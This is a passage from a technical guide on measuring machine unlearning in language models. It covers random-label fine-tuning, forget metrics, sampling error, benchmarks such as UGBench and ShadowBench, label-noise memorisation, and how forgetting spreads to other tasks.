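6. Repeat the run at that rate with three different random seeds. Run it once more from the pretrained model, and once with correct answers in place of random ones, to see what the extra training does by itself.
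7. Score the final checkpoint of each run on the test set, once.

Several signs during training suggest that something has gone wrong. The loss values assume single-token answers.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Training loss falls well below 0.693 | The program drew the labels once and the model is memorising them |
| Training loss swings widely or stays far above 0.693 | The learning rate is too high |
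| Validation accuracy settles well below 50% | The draw leaves out the correct answer, so the labels are flipped |
| Accuracy is near 50% but the model nearly always answers "yes" | A slight bias toward one word is hiding differences that remain in the probabilities |
| The two answers' combined probability falls | The model is losing the answer format |
| Unrelated scores fall together with the target score | The training is damaging the model generally |
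| Accuracy reaches 50% and then climbs again | The first crossing was noise |
| Almost nothing changes | The learning rate is too low, or the updates are so small that they vanish when the program rounds the weights to half precision |
| Accuracy is near 50% on the forget set but high on validation questions | The forgetting has not spread, which may be a genuine result and not a fault in the run |

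## Measuring forgetting on examples the model was not trained on

To measure how far forgetting has spread beyond the forget set, an evaluator needs the model's score on held-out examples and a baseline to compare it with.

### The forget gap and the forget ratio

Zhang and colleagues use two measures. The forget gap is how far above chance the model still scores:

forget gap = accuracy after forgetting − chance accuracy

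All their tasks have two options, so chance is 50 per cent, and a gap of zero means that the model does no better than guessing. The gap takes no account of how good the model was beforehand. The forget ratio does, by giving the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost:

forget ratio = (fine-tuned accuracy − accuracy after forgetting) / (fine-tuned accuracy − chance accuracy)

Suppose two models both end at 55 per cent accuracy, 5 points above chance. The one that started at 95 per cent has lost 40 of its 45 points above chance, a ratio of 0.89. The one that started at 56 per cent has lost 1 of its 6 points, a ratio of 0.17.

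The ratio is unreliable when the fine-tuned model starts barely above chance. An error of two percentage points in the final accuracy changes the ratio by 0.04 for the model that started at 95 per cent, but by 0.33 for the one that started at 56 per cent. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the final accuracy is below chance, or be negative if accuracy rises. It is best to publish the accuracies alongside the ratio.

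Comparing accuracy with a chance level of 50 per cent can also mislead when a yes-or-no test has more of one answer than the other. If 70 per cent of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 70 per cent, 20 points above chance, even though it ignores the question. Averaging its accuracy on the "yes" questions (100 per cent) and the "no" questions (zero) gives 50 per cent, which is a fairer measure of its performance.

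### Results on new questions

Zhang and colleagues' models learned to give near-random answers on the forget set, but on held-out questions forgetting ranged from complete to almost none. The table gives held-out accuracy after training on random answers to 1,000 examples and, in a second experiment, to 100 examples. The forget gap is this accuracy minus 0.50.

| Task | What the model has to judge | 1,000 examples | 100 examples |
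|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Whether a sentence fills in a pronoun correctly | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science questions | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| ToxiGen | Whether a statement is toxic | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| CREAK | Whether a claim about a person or thing is true | 0.77 | 0.71 |
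| SciQ | Science exam questions | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| PIQA | Which way of doing a physical task would work | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| PubMedQA | Questions about medical research abstracts | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| MathQA | Mathematical word problems | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science questions | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.50 | 0.77 |
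| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| CB | Whether a statement follows from a short text | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| COPA | Which of two events is the cause or effect | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 0.50 | 0.62 |

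Zhang and colleagues report 21 tasks, but their table and the list of names in their main text each have 19.

They conclude that models tend to forget entailment and grammar tasks more readily than tasks involving common sense and science. This fits the table only roughly, since MultiNLI and WNLI are entailment tasks and stayed high, whereas ARC Challenge fell to 0.50 even though its questions have the same source and format as those in ARC Easy. Knowing the type of task is therefore a poor substitute for testing, and the next section covers better predictors of forgetting.

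Zhang and colleagues compared the final accuracy on each task with the two earlier accuracies, measured before and after fine-tuning, and found three patterns. On some tasks, accuracy stayed close to its fine-tuned level. On others, it dropped but remained above that of the pretrained model. On the rest, it fell below the pretrained level, sometimes to chance.

The middle pattern means that random answers could not even fully undo what the model had just learned from the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues compare this to hysteresis in physics, as when iron stays partly magnetised after the magnetic field is removed. The forget ratio does not show this pattern. When the model in the earlier example went from 60 per cent to 90 and back to 65, the ratio was 0.63, which looks like substantial forgetting, so an evaluator should also report the pretrained accuracy.

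### How far the result depends on the set-up

The scores may be high because 1,000 examples were too few for forgetting to spread. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing 100 examples with 1,000, and concluded that the level of forgetting was similar. This holds for several of the most resistant tasks, with ARC Easy, PIQA and WNLI differing by two points or less. Other tasks differed more. Eight tasks ended at 0.50 with 1,000 examples, but none did with 100. BoolQ ended at 0.77 with 100 examples and 0.50 with 1,000.

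The larger set also meant more training steps. At three examples per step, 100 epochs take about 3,400 steps with 100 examples and 33,400 with 1,000. The extra steps, rather than the extra questions, may explain the BoolQ result. Training on the smaller set for ten times as many epochs would help show which mattered.

MultiNLI moved the other way, from 0.61 with 100 examples to 0.79 with 1,000. Five other tasks also ended higher with the larger set, but by no more than six points. Zhang and colleagues give one figure per task and set size, so it isn't clear whether the extra examples made forgetting spread less or the two runs differed by chance. Either way, this is a reason not to read much into any one task's exact position.

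Their second check used flipped labels. Random labels contain no rule for the model to learn, but flipped labels do: pick the wrong answer. A model that has the skill could apply this rule to new questions, so one might expect flipped labels to spread more easily. But, as mentioned earlier, the same tasks resisted. For this check, the lowest possible accuracy is 1 minus the fine-tuned accuracy, so the ratio becomes

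(fine-tuned accuracy − accuracy after forgetting) / (2 × fine-tuned accuracy − 1)

A model at chance has a ratio of 0.5 on this scale, but its ordinary forget ratio would be 1. The two experiments can be compared by their rankings of tasks, but not by their ratios.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-J-6B, an open model slightly weaker than Llama 2 7B, and on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Both were less accurate than Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning, but broadly the same tasks resisted forgetting. The GPT-2 results are weaker evidence than they seem, because lower fine-tuned accuracy makes the forget ratio noisier.

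All three models date from 2023 or earlier. No one appears to have published a replication on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the same tasks would be hard to make current models forget.

In the closest recent work, *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) trained 20 open model configurations to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, then tried to make the models behave as if they had never seen certain categories. They tested each unlearned model separately on the deleted training messages and on unseen messages from the same categories, and compared its predictions with those of a model trained without the deleted data. The distance between the two models' predictions runs from 0 (identical) to 1. In a small Qwen model, SimNPO, a successor to gradient ascent, reduced this distance by 0.359 on the deleted messages and 0.280 on the unseen ones, so most of the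 effect carried over to messages the model was not trained on.

Wu and Lim also included a control called uniformization. Going by the name, it spreads probability evenly over the options, which would make it closely related to random labels. It brought the model closer to the retrained one but exceeded their limits on side effects, which allowed accuracy on the other categories to fall by at most two points and calibration error to rise by at most two. This was one configuration on one small model, so it doesn't settle how random labels would do.

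### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which option the model scores higher, not on the size of the margin. A model that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.51 therefore has an accuracy of 100 per cent. But its average loss on random labels is 0.6933, and the minimum possible is 0.6931, so as measured by the loss it was trained on, it has forgotten the task almost perfectly.

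If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 on every question, it will be right 51 per cent of the time when answers are drawn according to their probabilities, but every time when the user takes the likelier answer. The 0.86 for ARC Easy could come from a model that strongly favours the answers it chooses or from one that barely favours them, and the table doesn't show which. In a separate analysis of the order in which models forget examples, Zhang and colleagues do use probabilities, and count an example as forgotten once the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.6. By that standard, the model at 0.51 would have forgotten every question.

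The opposite mistake is possible too. A model can score 50 per cent by being confidently right on half the questions and confidently wrong on the rest. Its average probability for the correct answer is then also 0.50, so an evaluator needs the average probability of the chosen answer as well:

| Probability given to the correct answer | Accuracy | Average for the correct answer | Average for the chosen answer |
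|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on every question | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.51 on every question | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 on half, 0.05 on half | 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Just above 0.50 on half, just below on half | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the last row is what random labels are supposed to produce.

With more than two options, the margin becomes the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong one. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) reports this alongside accuracy on 120 questions for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. The instructions require a single letter from A to D, so the model can't lower its accuracy by declining to answer. The paper also counts how often the correct option is the least probable. This helps detect flipped labels, because a model that has lost the answer should rank it last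 about a quarter of the time, while one that has learned to avoid it will do so much more often.

The wrong options also affect the score. Wu and Lim's retrained model had never trained on examples from the deleted categories, but the category names gave it some help. For one group of deleted categories, it chose the right name for 27 per cent of the deleted messages with all 77 options. With only 12 options, it got 46 per cent when the wrong ones were similar in meaning and 80 per cent when they were random. A model can also sometimes rule out the random wrong answers in Zhang and colleagues' questions without knowing the right ones. This doesn't bias a comparison of the same questions before and after forgetting, but a forget gap of 20 points doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of remaining skill on different tasks.

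### How many questions the test needs

Even a well-chosen measure is subject to sampling error. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95 per cent of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. When the true accuracy is near 50 per cent, this margin is about 3 points either way for 1,000 questions and about 13 points for 56.

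Zhang and colleagues don't list the sizes of their test sets, and some of these tasks have little data. The public validation set has 56 examples for CB and 71 for WNLI. If they used those sets, the difference between 0.61 and 0.50 on CB is six questions, and a score of 0.50 is compatible with any true accuracy between 37 and 63 per cent. The rule of stopping once test accuracy fell below 50 per cent makes this worse, because accuracy on a small test set is more likely to fall below that level by chance.

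WNLI's score of 0.97 on 71 questions puts the true accuracy between roughly 90 and 99 per cent, so sampling error can't explain why the score is so far above chance. But a quirk of a few puzzles can largely determine the score on a test this small. Before calling WNLI the hardest task in the table to forget, an evaluator should check how many separate puzzles the questions come from and whether one answer is much more common than the other.

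No finite test can show that the forget gap is exactly zero. It can only show that the gap is probably smaller than some limit, and the necessary number of questions rises with the square of the precision:

| Margin of error at 50% accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 380 |
| 3 points | about 1,070 |
| 1 point | about 9,600 |

Small changes are easier to detect when both models answer the same questions. Suppose that between two checkpoints, 20 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and five go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points. Only the 25 answers that changed contribute to the error, and the standard error of the difference is about √25/1,000, or half a point. The drop is three times this standard error, even though it is smaller than the 3-point margin of error on a single accuracy score.

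*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a simple way to report these changes, dividing each one by its standard error. After unlearning, the model's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, was 3.7 points lower than the comparison model's, a difference of six problems, or 0.67 standard errors. On HellaSwag, a much larger test of common sense, a difference of 0.6 points was 0.89 standard errors. All the differences were within 1.2 standard errors. The paper applies the same standard to gains and losses, so it describes the model's general abilities as preserved and doesn't claim that they improved.

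These calculations cover only the variation from the choice of test questions. Training again with different random labels and a different order of examples could produce a different model. Wu and Lim point out that their intervals for a single trained model leave out this second source of variation, and they found that the gains from SimNPO varied considerably between random seeds. This is why the three seeds in the run plan above are a minimum.

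### The same problem with other unlearning methods

Methods other than random labels also have weak results outside the forget set. Most of that evidence comes from attempts to remove facts or texts, where a held-out example is harder to define. It is easy to write new problems to test whether a model has forgotten arithmetic, but not new sentences that would test whether it has forgotten a particular novel.

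Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, generate a substitute. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set and look for new sentences that the fine-tuning makes more probable, reasoning that the model must have learned something relevant to them. Their program writes continuations of sentences in the forget set, then rephrases them repeatedly to move them away from the forget set in the model's internal representations. It keeps a sentence only if it is fluent, if fine-tuning raised its probability enough, and if it is at least 1.5 times as far from its nearest neighbours in the forget set as those sentences typically are from each other. A hundred such sentences are enough for a test.

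They applied this to three models of seven or eight billion parameters and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic online comments and text on biological weapons. They used two unlearning methods, NPO, which makes the forget-set text less probable than it was in the original model, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on that text. They scored each of the 18 resulting models with seven common measures of forgetting.

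In 61.1 per cent of the 126 comparisons, the average score on the new sentences differed from that on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. Such differences were most common for the novel, occurring in 38 of 42 comparisons, against 22 for the weapons text and 17 for the toxic comments. They usually meant less forgetting on the new sentences, but in nine cases they meant more.

Jia and colleagues chose the sentences to expose failures, so the 61.1 per cent doesn't measure how often forgetting fails to spread in general. When they relaxed the distance requirement, the differences shrank, some of them nearly to zero. They also compare scores after unlearning rather than how far each score fell, so part of the difference may have existed before unlearning. Still, the results show that a model can score well on the forget set and much worse on related text.

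Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, ask for less creative test material. Their benchmark, UGBench, takes a fact that the model should forget, such as that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, and tests it in four other ways:

- rewording the question
- calling Charles by his full name
- reversing the question to ask for William's father
- asking for the birthday of Charles's son, which requires the fact as an intermediate step

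Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on two models, Phi-1.3B and Llama 2 7B, with questions about TOFU's invented authors, the Harry Potter books and real-world facts. The methods consistently failed to generalise, and the unlearned models could still recall paraphrased versions of the answers. The version published in July 2026 covers 15 methods and reaches the same conclusion. Some of the question sets are small, with 50 questions to forget for Harry Potter and 73 for the changed names, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

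The target in UGBench is the score of a model that never trained on the facts, not zero. An unlearned model should come close to that score on both the original and the reworded questions. Studies of random-label fine-tuning usually have no such model to compare against, because it is hard to pretrain a model without any science, so they use chance accuracy instead.

Rewording a question is also a weaker test of forgetting than asking a new one, as Zhang and colleagues did. But they used the same two-option format throughout, and the format may matter. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tested facts about well-known people as direct questions, gaps to fill in and multiple-choice questions, and found that forgetting trained in one form often failed to carry over to another. This is partly because a multiple-choice reply can be a single letter that never appeared as an answer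 in the forget set. Random labels could cause the reverse problem, where a model scores 50 per cent on two-option science questions but still writes a correct answer when given no options. An evaluator should therefore also test the skill in at least one format that the training did not use.

Tests that use indirect questions need a control group. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) describe a person or thing without naming it and ask which other fact is true of it. They tried gradient ascent and two of its successors on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. On the Qwen model, one of the successors, negative preference optimization (NPO), cut the overlap between the model's direct answers and the correct ones from 0.311 to 0.112, but the model still answered 65 per cent of the indirect questions correctly, down from 100. In about nine cases out of ten, it wrote the supposedly forgotten name in its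 reasoning.

Llama's accuracy on the indirect questions fell further, to between 35 and 40 per cent, but at least part of the drop was general damage to the model. Its accuracy on control questions that it should still have been able to answer also fell, from 100 per cent to between 37 and 52 per cent. With NPO, the two scores were less than two points apart, so nearly all of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

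## Why forgetting spreads in some tasks and not in others

Zhang and colleagues trained every task in the same way, but forgetting spread to new questions in only some of them. The model trained on RTE, an entailment task, guessed on new questions too. After training on ARC Easy, it still got most new science questions right, as if it had memorised the forget set as a list of exceptions and kept the general rule. The training loss is equally low for both outcomes, so the difference must come from the tasks or from how the model represents them.

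### What predicts forgetting across tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared each task's forget ratio with its difficulty, the model's confidence, and how much the model's internal representations vary between questions.

Difficulty, measured by accuracy after fine-tuning, doesn't explain why models forget some tasks more than others. Models forgot ARC Challenge more than ARC Easy, even though its science questions are harder.

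Confidence is a more promising explanation, because a strong preference for one answer should take larger weight changes to undo. In the simplified two-option case, if training moves each question's log-odds separately, at a rate proportional to the slope p − ½, lowering a probability from 0.999 to 0.6 takes about 2.3 times as long as lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues measured the model's confidence before the forgetting stage as the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. Tasks with lower confidence tended to show more forgetting. They describe this link as weak or partial in the abstract and results, but they write in the conclusion that confidence isn't predictive. A weak link is the better reading because the comparison is in the results.

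Even that link may reflect accuracy rather than confidence. The model is right whenever the correct answer has more than half of the relative probability, so average confidence in the correct answer tends to rise with accuracy. Zhang and colleagues treat confidence and difficulty as distinct, but a test using the probability of whichever answer the model prefers would separate them better.

To measure how broad a task is, they took the model's hidden state (the list of numbers a layer computes) at the last token of each question. If hᵢ is the hidden state for question i and h̄ is the average over n questions, the total variance is

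(1/n) Σ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

Low variance in the hidden states means that the model represents the questions similarly. Tasks with lower variance showed more forgetting, which fits the idea that broad tasks are harder to forget. A trainer can compute the variance in advance from the questions alone. However, it is unclear which layer the hidden states came from, because the paper gives the next-to-last layer in the text and the fifth from last in the plot's caption. Anyone repeating the analysis should try both layers and check the wording of the questions, since questions that all end in the same phrase may have similar hidden states at the last token even if they cover many subjects.

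Both correlations use one data point per task. With 21 tasks, a correlation must exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The tasks also aren't independent, since several test entailment and two come from the same collection of science questions.

### Predicting which examples a model forgets

None of these measures predicted which individual questions the model forgot. This is a problem for the confidence explanation, which should also hold for individual questions. If strong preferences took longer to undo, the model should first forget the questions it was unsure about. The link between confidence and forgetting across tasks may therefore come from something correlated with confidence, such as breadth.

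Looking inside the model may work better, at least for facts. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) identified the circuit for each example, meaning the connections in the network that matter most for its output. It scored each example by whether its circuit was more like those of examples known to be easy or hard to unlearn. On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, the average effectiveness of four unlearning methods was 57.8 with the standard forget set, 43.7 with a set chosen to be hard and 61.1 with one chosen to be easy. The hard examples relied on longer pathways that were closer to the model's output.

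Cheng and colleagues had to run unlearning first to find their reference examples, so the score extends known results to similar examples. They also used gradient difference and related methods rather than random labels.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to predict forgetting from measurements at the start of fine-tuning. They nudged a model's weights in a few directions and recorded how much each nudge changed the model's preference for the correct answer to each fact. These measurements predicted the effects of other small nudges, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 across six models. But all five of their predictions of actual forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked. Their models were learning new facts, not random answers, but training on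 random answers may also change a model's weights too much for early measurements to be reliable.

### Learned first, forgotten last

Zhang and colleagues found a weak tendency for the model to relearn first the examples it had forgotten last. For each example, they recorded the first epoch of random-label training in which the probability of the correct answer fell to 0.6 or below. They then fine-tuned the same model on correct answers again and recorded when the probability rose back to 0.6. For this stage they lowered the learning rate to 0.00003, because otherwise the model would have relearned everything in one epoch. They left out examples that never crossed the threshold, and tasks with 100 or fewer remaining examples.

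The experiment's design alone could produce some of this pattern. Relearning starts from the model that has forgotten the task, so an example that dropped below 0.6 only near the end of forgetting may still be close to that threshold and cross it again sooner. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learning order may depend more on the model's initial state than on how difficult the examples are.

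Image classifiers show a stronger version of the pattern. In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) trained classifiers on a series of tasks and found that examples learned early were rarely forgotten when the classifier was trained on new tasks. This forgetting was a side effect of learning new tasks, so the result may not apply to deliberate unlearning.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) has a result that suggests the opposite of "first learned, last forgotten". In Phi-1.5, a small language model, gradient ascent worked better on examples where the model had generalised early. Sets of 50 such examples averaged 0.344 on a score where lower means more complete forgetting, compared with 0.518 for other examples. Generalising early isn't quite the same as learning an example early, but the result is a reason not to treat the pattern as a law.

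### Keeping the rule while memorising exceptions

Research on label noise (wrong answers in training data) may explain what happened on ARC Easy. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, with wrong sums for 5 per cent of the additions. Each wrong sum differed from the correct one in every digit, so a model could not get any of its digits by adding correctly.

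The models first learned to add, judging by the first digit of their answers. By step 4,000 they gave the correct answers to nearly all the mislabelled problems, although they had never seen those answers in training. After step 5,000 they began to give the wrong labels instead. By the end they had memorised nearly all of those labels and still got nearly all new addition problems right.

The models also still computed the correct sums internally. Du and colleagues decoded the output of a middle layer as if it were the last. For the mislabelled problems, this gave the correct first digit about half the time and the memorised wrong one about a tenth of the time. One layer later, the correct digit appeared close to 0 per cent of the time and the memorised one close to 100 per cent.

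The exception was visible in a single neuron, which normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. After the model memorised this wrong answer, the neuron's response to the problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, but its overall pattern of responses stayed largely the same.

A second task suggests that memorisation even depends on the general procedure. The models had to answer questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in the training data. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the models' activations, the models also became worse at giving the memorised wrong answers. In principle, the models could have memorised those answers without working out who the mentor was.

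A rule can survive much heavier noise than this. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using data with up to 80 per cent wrong labels. Networks solve this task using periodic patterns in their weights. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, accuracy on new problems was nearly perfect even at 80 per cent noise. The complete network did far worse because what it had memorised masked the rule. This filter requires knowing what form the rule takes. Selecting the most important neurons, which doesn't require that knowledge, helped much less.

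Their networks also memorised the wrong labels slightly faster than they learned the correct ones, whereas Du and colleagues' models learned the correct ones first. Liu and Lu think this may be because they trained on the whole dataset at every step, which can give each wrongly labelled example more influence. So a model can keep the rule alongside the exceptions without having learned the rule first.

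Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found something similar in image classifiers. They gave 80 per cent of the training images a random label, which made about 72 per cent of all the labels wrong, since some random labels happened to be correct. A network trained this way on handwritten digits got 34 per cent of the test images right. A simple classifier that used the network's later layers got over 80 per cent right, even though it was trained on the same corrupted labels.

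In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tracked this hidden ability during training. In most networks, the internal classifier's accuracy and the network's own accuracy rose together at first. Later the network's accuracy fell sharply, while the classifier's usually fell less. In many cases, they could immediately restore some of the network's lost accuracy by replacing the output layer's weights with values from a linear version of the classifier. The noisy labels had apparently damaged the output layer more than the earlier layers. The main exception was ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested.

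### How far this carries over to random labels

These studies make the ARC Easy result less surprising, but in most of them the model could still learn the rule from the labels. In Liu and Lu's data with 80 per cent noise, 20 per cent of the problems were labelled with the correct remainder. Each of the 112 wrong remainders had about a 0.7 per cent chance of being the label, so the correct one was still 28 times as likely as any particular wrong one. A coin flip between two answers gives no information about which is correct, so a skill can survive random-label fine-tuning only if the training leaves intact something the model learned earlier. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that generalisation eventually collapses as noise increases.

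Ketha and Ramaswamy came closest to this situation when they randomised every label. The network trained on handwritten digits then scored at chance, but an internal classifier built with the true labels got 95 per cent. Some of that 95 per cent may reflect similarities between the images rather than a preserved skill, because their follow-up found that such classifiers do well above chance even on untrained networks with random weights.

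The labels in these studies were also fixed, so the models could memorise specific wrong answers. If the labels are redrawn during training, the only useful exception a model can store is that the answers to a question are equally likely. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model stores that the same way it stores a wrong answer to a sum.

Most of these networks also started from random weights, while Zhang and colleagues' model was already pretrained. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers pretrained models. One experiment fine-tuned them to classify reviews as positive or negative, with some labels flipped:

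| Model | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-2 | 91% | 76% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 94% | 58% |

The same noise on the same task did little harm to one model but brought another close to chance. Most labels were still correct, so labels chosen by coin flip would be a harsher test. Zhang and colleagues found that broadly the same tasks resisted forgetting in three models, but the difference between these two models suggests that the model can matter a great deal too.

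### Why breadth might matter

A simple calculation shows how breadth could decide between guessing everywhere and memorising exceptions. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this account. Suppose the log-odds of the correct answer to question i is w · xᵢ, where w is the set of trainable weights and xᵢ is a fixed list of features that distinguishes the correct answer from the wrong one. An average random-label step on question i then changes the log-odds for question j by

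Δzⱼ = −η(pᵢ − ½)(xᵢ · xⱼ)

If the two lists of features point in similar directions, a step that weakens the model's preference on one question also weakens its preference on the other. If they are perpendicular, the step doesn't change its preference on the other question. Training on 1,000 questions can change w in at most 1,000 directions, while a hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions. The forget set might therefore cover all the directions that a narrow task uses, but only some of those that a broad task uses. On the broad task, the model would guess on every question in the forget set but still use the rest of the rule on new questions.

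This would explain why total variance predicts forgetting, but only weakly. Questions that differ a lot along a single direction have high total variance, but a small forget set would still cover them. A better measure would be the effective number of directions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions of the hidden states. It equals k when the questions vary equally in k directions.

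The existing evidence is mixed. Several tasks fell to chance accuracy only with the larger forget set, as expected if that set covered more directions, but ARC Easy barely changed. Zhang and colleagues also say that on resistant tasks, models stay accurate even on questions very similar to those in the forget set. That counts against this account unless similar questions can have quite different features. Fine-tuning also changes the features, and Su and Zhang's failed predictions suggest that linear approximations may be unreliable over a whole training run.

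Luo and colleagues suggest another reason tasks might vary. In their artificial grammar, a model took longer to stop using higher-level rules, because the fine-tuning data gave a weaker signal about them. The time was proportional to m^(ℓ/2), where ℓ is the rule's level and m is the number of alternative rules kept for each symbol. With m = 3, the highest of the four levels took about five times as long as the lowest. Common sense might depend on similarly abstract patterns. But this explains why forgetting is slow better than why it fails to spread, because once a model guesses on the whole forget set, further training does little to make it forget the rest of the task.

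### An experiment to separate the explanations

Arithmetic would make a good test because a program can generate as many new problems as needed. Each problem would offer a correct and a wrong sum. A narrow version of the task would use one format, and a broad version would mix equations, word problems, prices and times. The experimenter would fine-tune models on each version to the same two confidence levels, one low and one high, so that breadth and confidence varied independently.

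Each model would then see 100,000 random labels, the most that Zhang and colleagues' runs used. Half of the models would see 1,000 problems a hundred times each, and the others would see 100,000 different problems once. Memorising exceptions can lower the loss only if problems repeat. With new problems every time, the model has to start guessing in general. The explanations predict different results on held-out problems:

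| Explanation | Effect of breadth | Effect of confidence | Effect of repeating problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preferences take longer to undo | Little | High confidence resists more | Little |
| The model memorises exceptions | Broad task resists more if problems repeat | Little | Forgetting spreads less |
| Abstract rules get a weaker signal | Broad task resists more, even on the forget set | Little | Little |

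A further check would be to change one digit in each problem from the repeated forget set. If the model had memorised exceptions tied closely to the original problems, it should go back to choosing the correct sum on the changed ones.

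## Effects on other tasks and on general behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on random answers to one task can damage its other skills while leaving the target skill in place. Zhang and colleagues found this by testing the fine-tuned model on all the other tasks.

### Reading the cross-task grid

The results form a grid in which each row is a task the model was trained to forget, each column is a task it was then tested on, and each cell gives the forget ratio. If forgetting were well targeted, only the cells where the row and column are the same task would have high values.

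In the published grid, each row shows how widely the damage from one forget set spreads, and each column shows how easily the model forgets one task, whatever it trained on. Accuracy loss depends much more on the tested task than on the trained one. Entailment and grammar tasks tended to lose accuracy under many different forget sets, while commonsense tasks mostly kept theirs. Many tasks lost more accuracy when the model trained on another task's random answers than when it trained on their own. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions correctly but began to guess on entailment. The grids for flipped labels, GPT-J-6B and GPT-2 show similar trends.

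The rows differ somewhat. Fine-tuning on random answers to commonsense questions harmed performance on other tasks the most, although those runs also tended to be longer.

Part of the pattern may come from how the forget ratio is calculated. When the trained and tested tasks are the same, the model has already learned the tested task from correct answers. When they differ, it has learned a different task. Suppose the pretrained model scores 60 per cent on an entailment task and would reach 90 if fine-tuned on it. A model fine-tuned on science might still score 60 on entailment before it sees any random answers. If the ratio uses 90 as the starting accuracy, this model already has a forget ratio of 0.75, even though it hasn't forgotten anything. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which starting accuracy they used in these cells. The model's accuracy on the tested task just before training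 on random answers would be a fairer choice.

The answer format may matter too. Entailment questions often have the same two possible answers, such as "true" and "false". A small shift toward one word could reduce accuracy to 50 per cent on a balanced test, even if the model still distinguished entailed sentences from the rest as well as before. Science answers differ between questions, so no single shift would affect them all. Counting how often the model outputs each word would help test this explanation.

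### What this means for targeted removal

Choosing a forget set gives a trainer limited control over what the model forgets. Someone trying to remove science knowledge could end up with a model that still knows science but can no longer judge entailment. Switching to another task's random answers may lower the target score further, but it makes the training even less specific to the target.

A control run can show how much of the forgetting depends on the forget set. The trainer trains a second copy of the fine-tuned model for the same number of steps on random answers to an unrelated task. If science accuracy falls from 90 to 55 per cent after training on random science answers, and to 58 per cent after training on random answers to pronoun puzzles, the science questions account for only three points of the 35-point drop.

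A retain set can limit the damage, but it probably needs to include the tasks at risk. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that unlearned refusals on one subject, either cybersecurity or safety, and then refused less on unrelated subjects such as bias. Adding a small retain set from the affected subjects largely restored those refusals.

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on advice that was right in its own setting, such as keeping research data so that others can check the results. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. Mixing in general safety examples didn't reliably prevent this, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one, but mixing in examples about user privacy did. A trainer therefore has to find out which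 tasks suffer before choosing the retain set.

### A plan for checking side effects

The plan below uses a science forget set as an example. Each test should compare the model just before the random-label stage, the model after it, and a control trained on correct answers for the same number of steps.

| What to test | Example | What a drop would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Close neighbours | Medicine, geography, school mathematics | The forgetting has spread to related knowledge worth keeping |
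| Unrelated tasks | Entailment, grammar, reading comprehension | The damage isn't specific to science |
| Free text | Summaries, explanations, ordinary conversation | The model has lost fluency or copies the format of the forget set |
| The same task in another format | Science questions without answer options | The forgetting extends beyond the two-option format |

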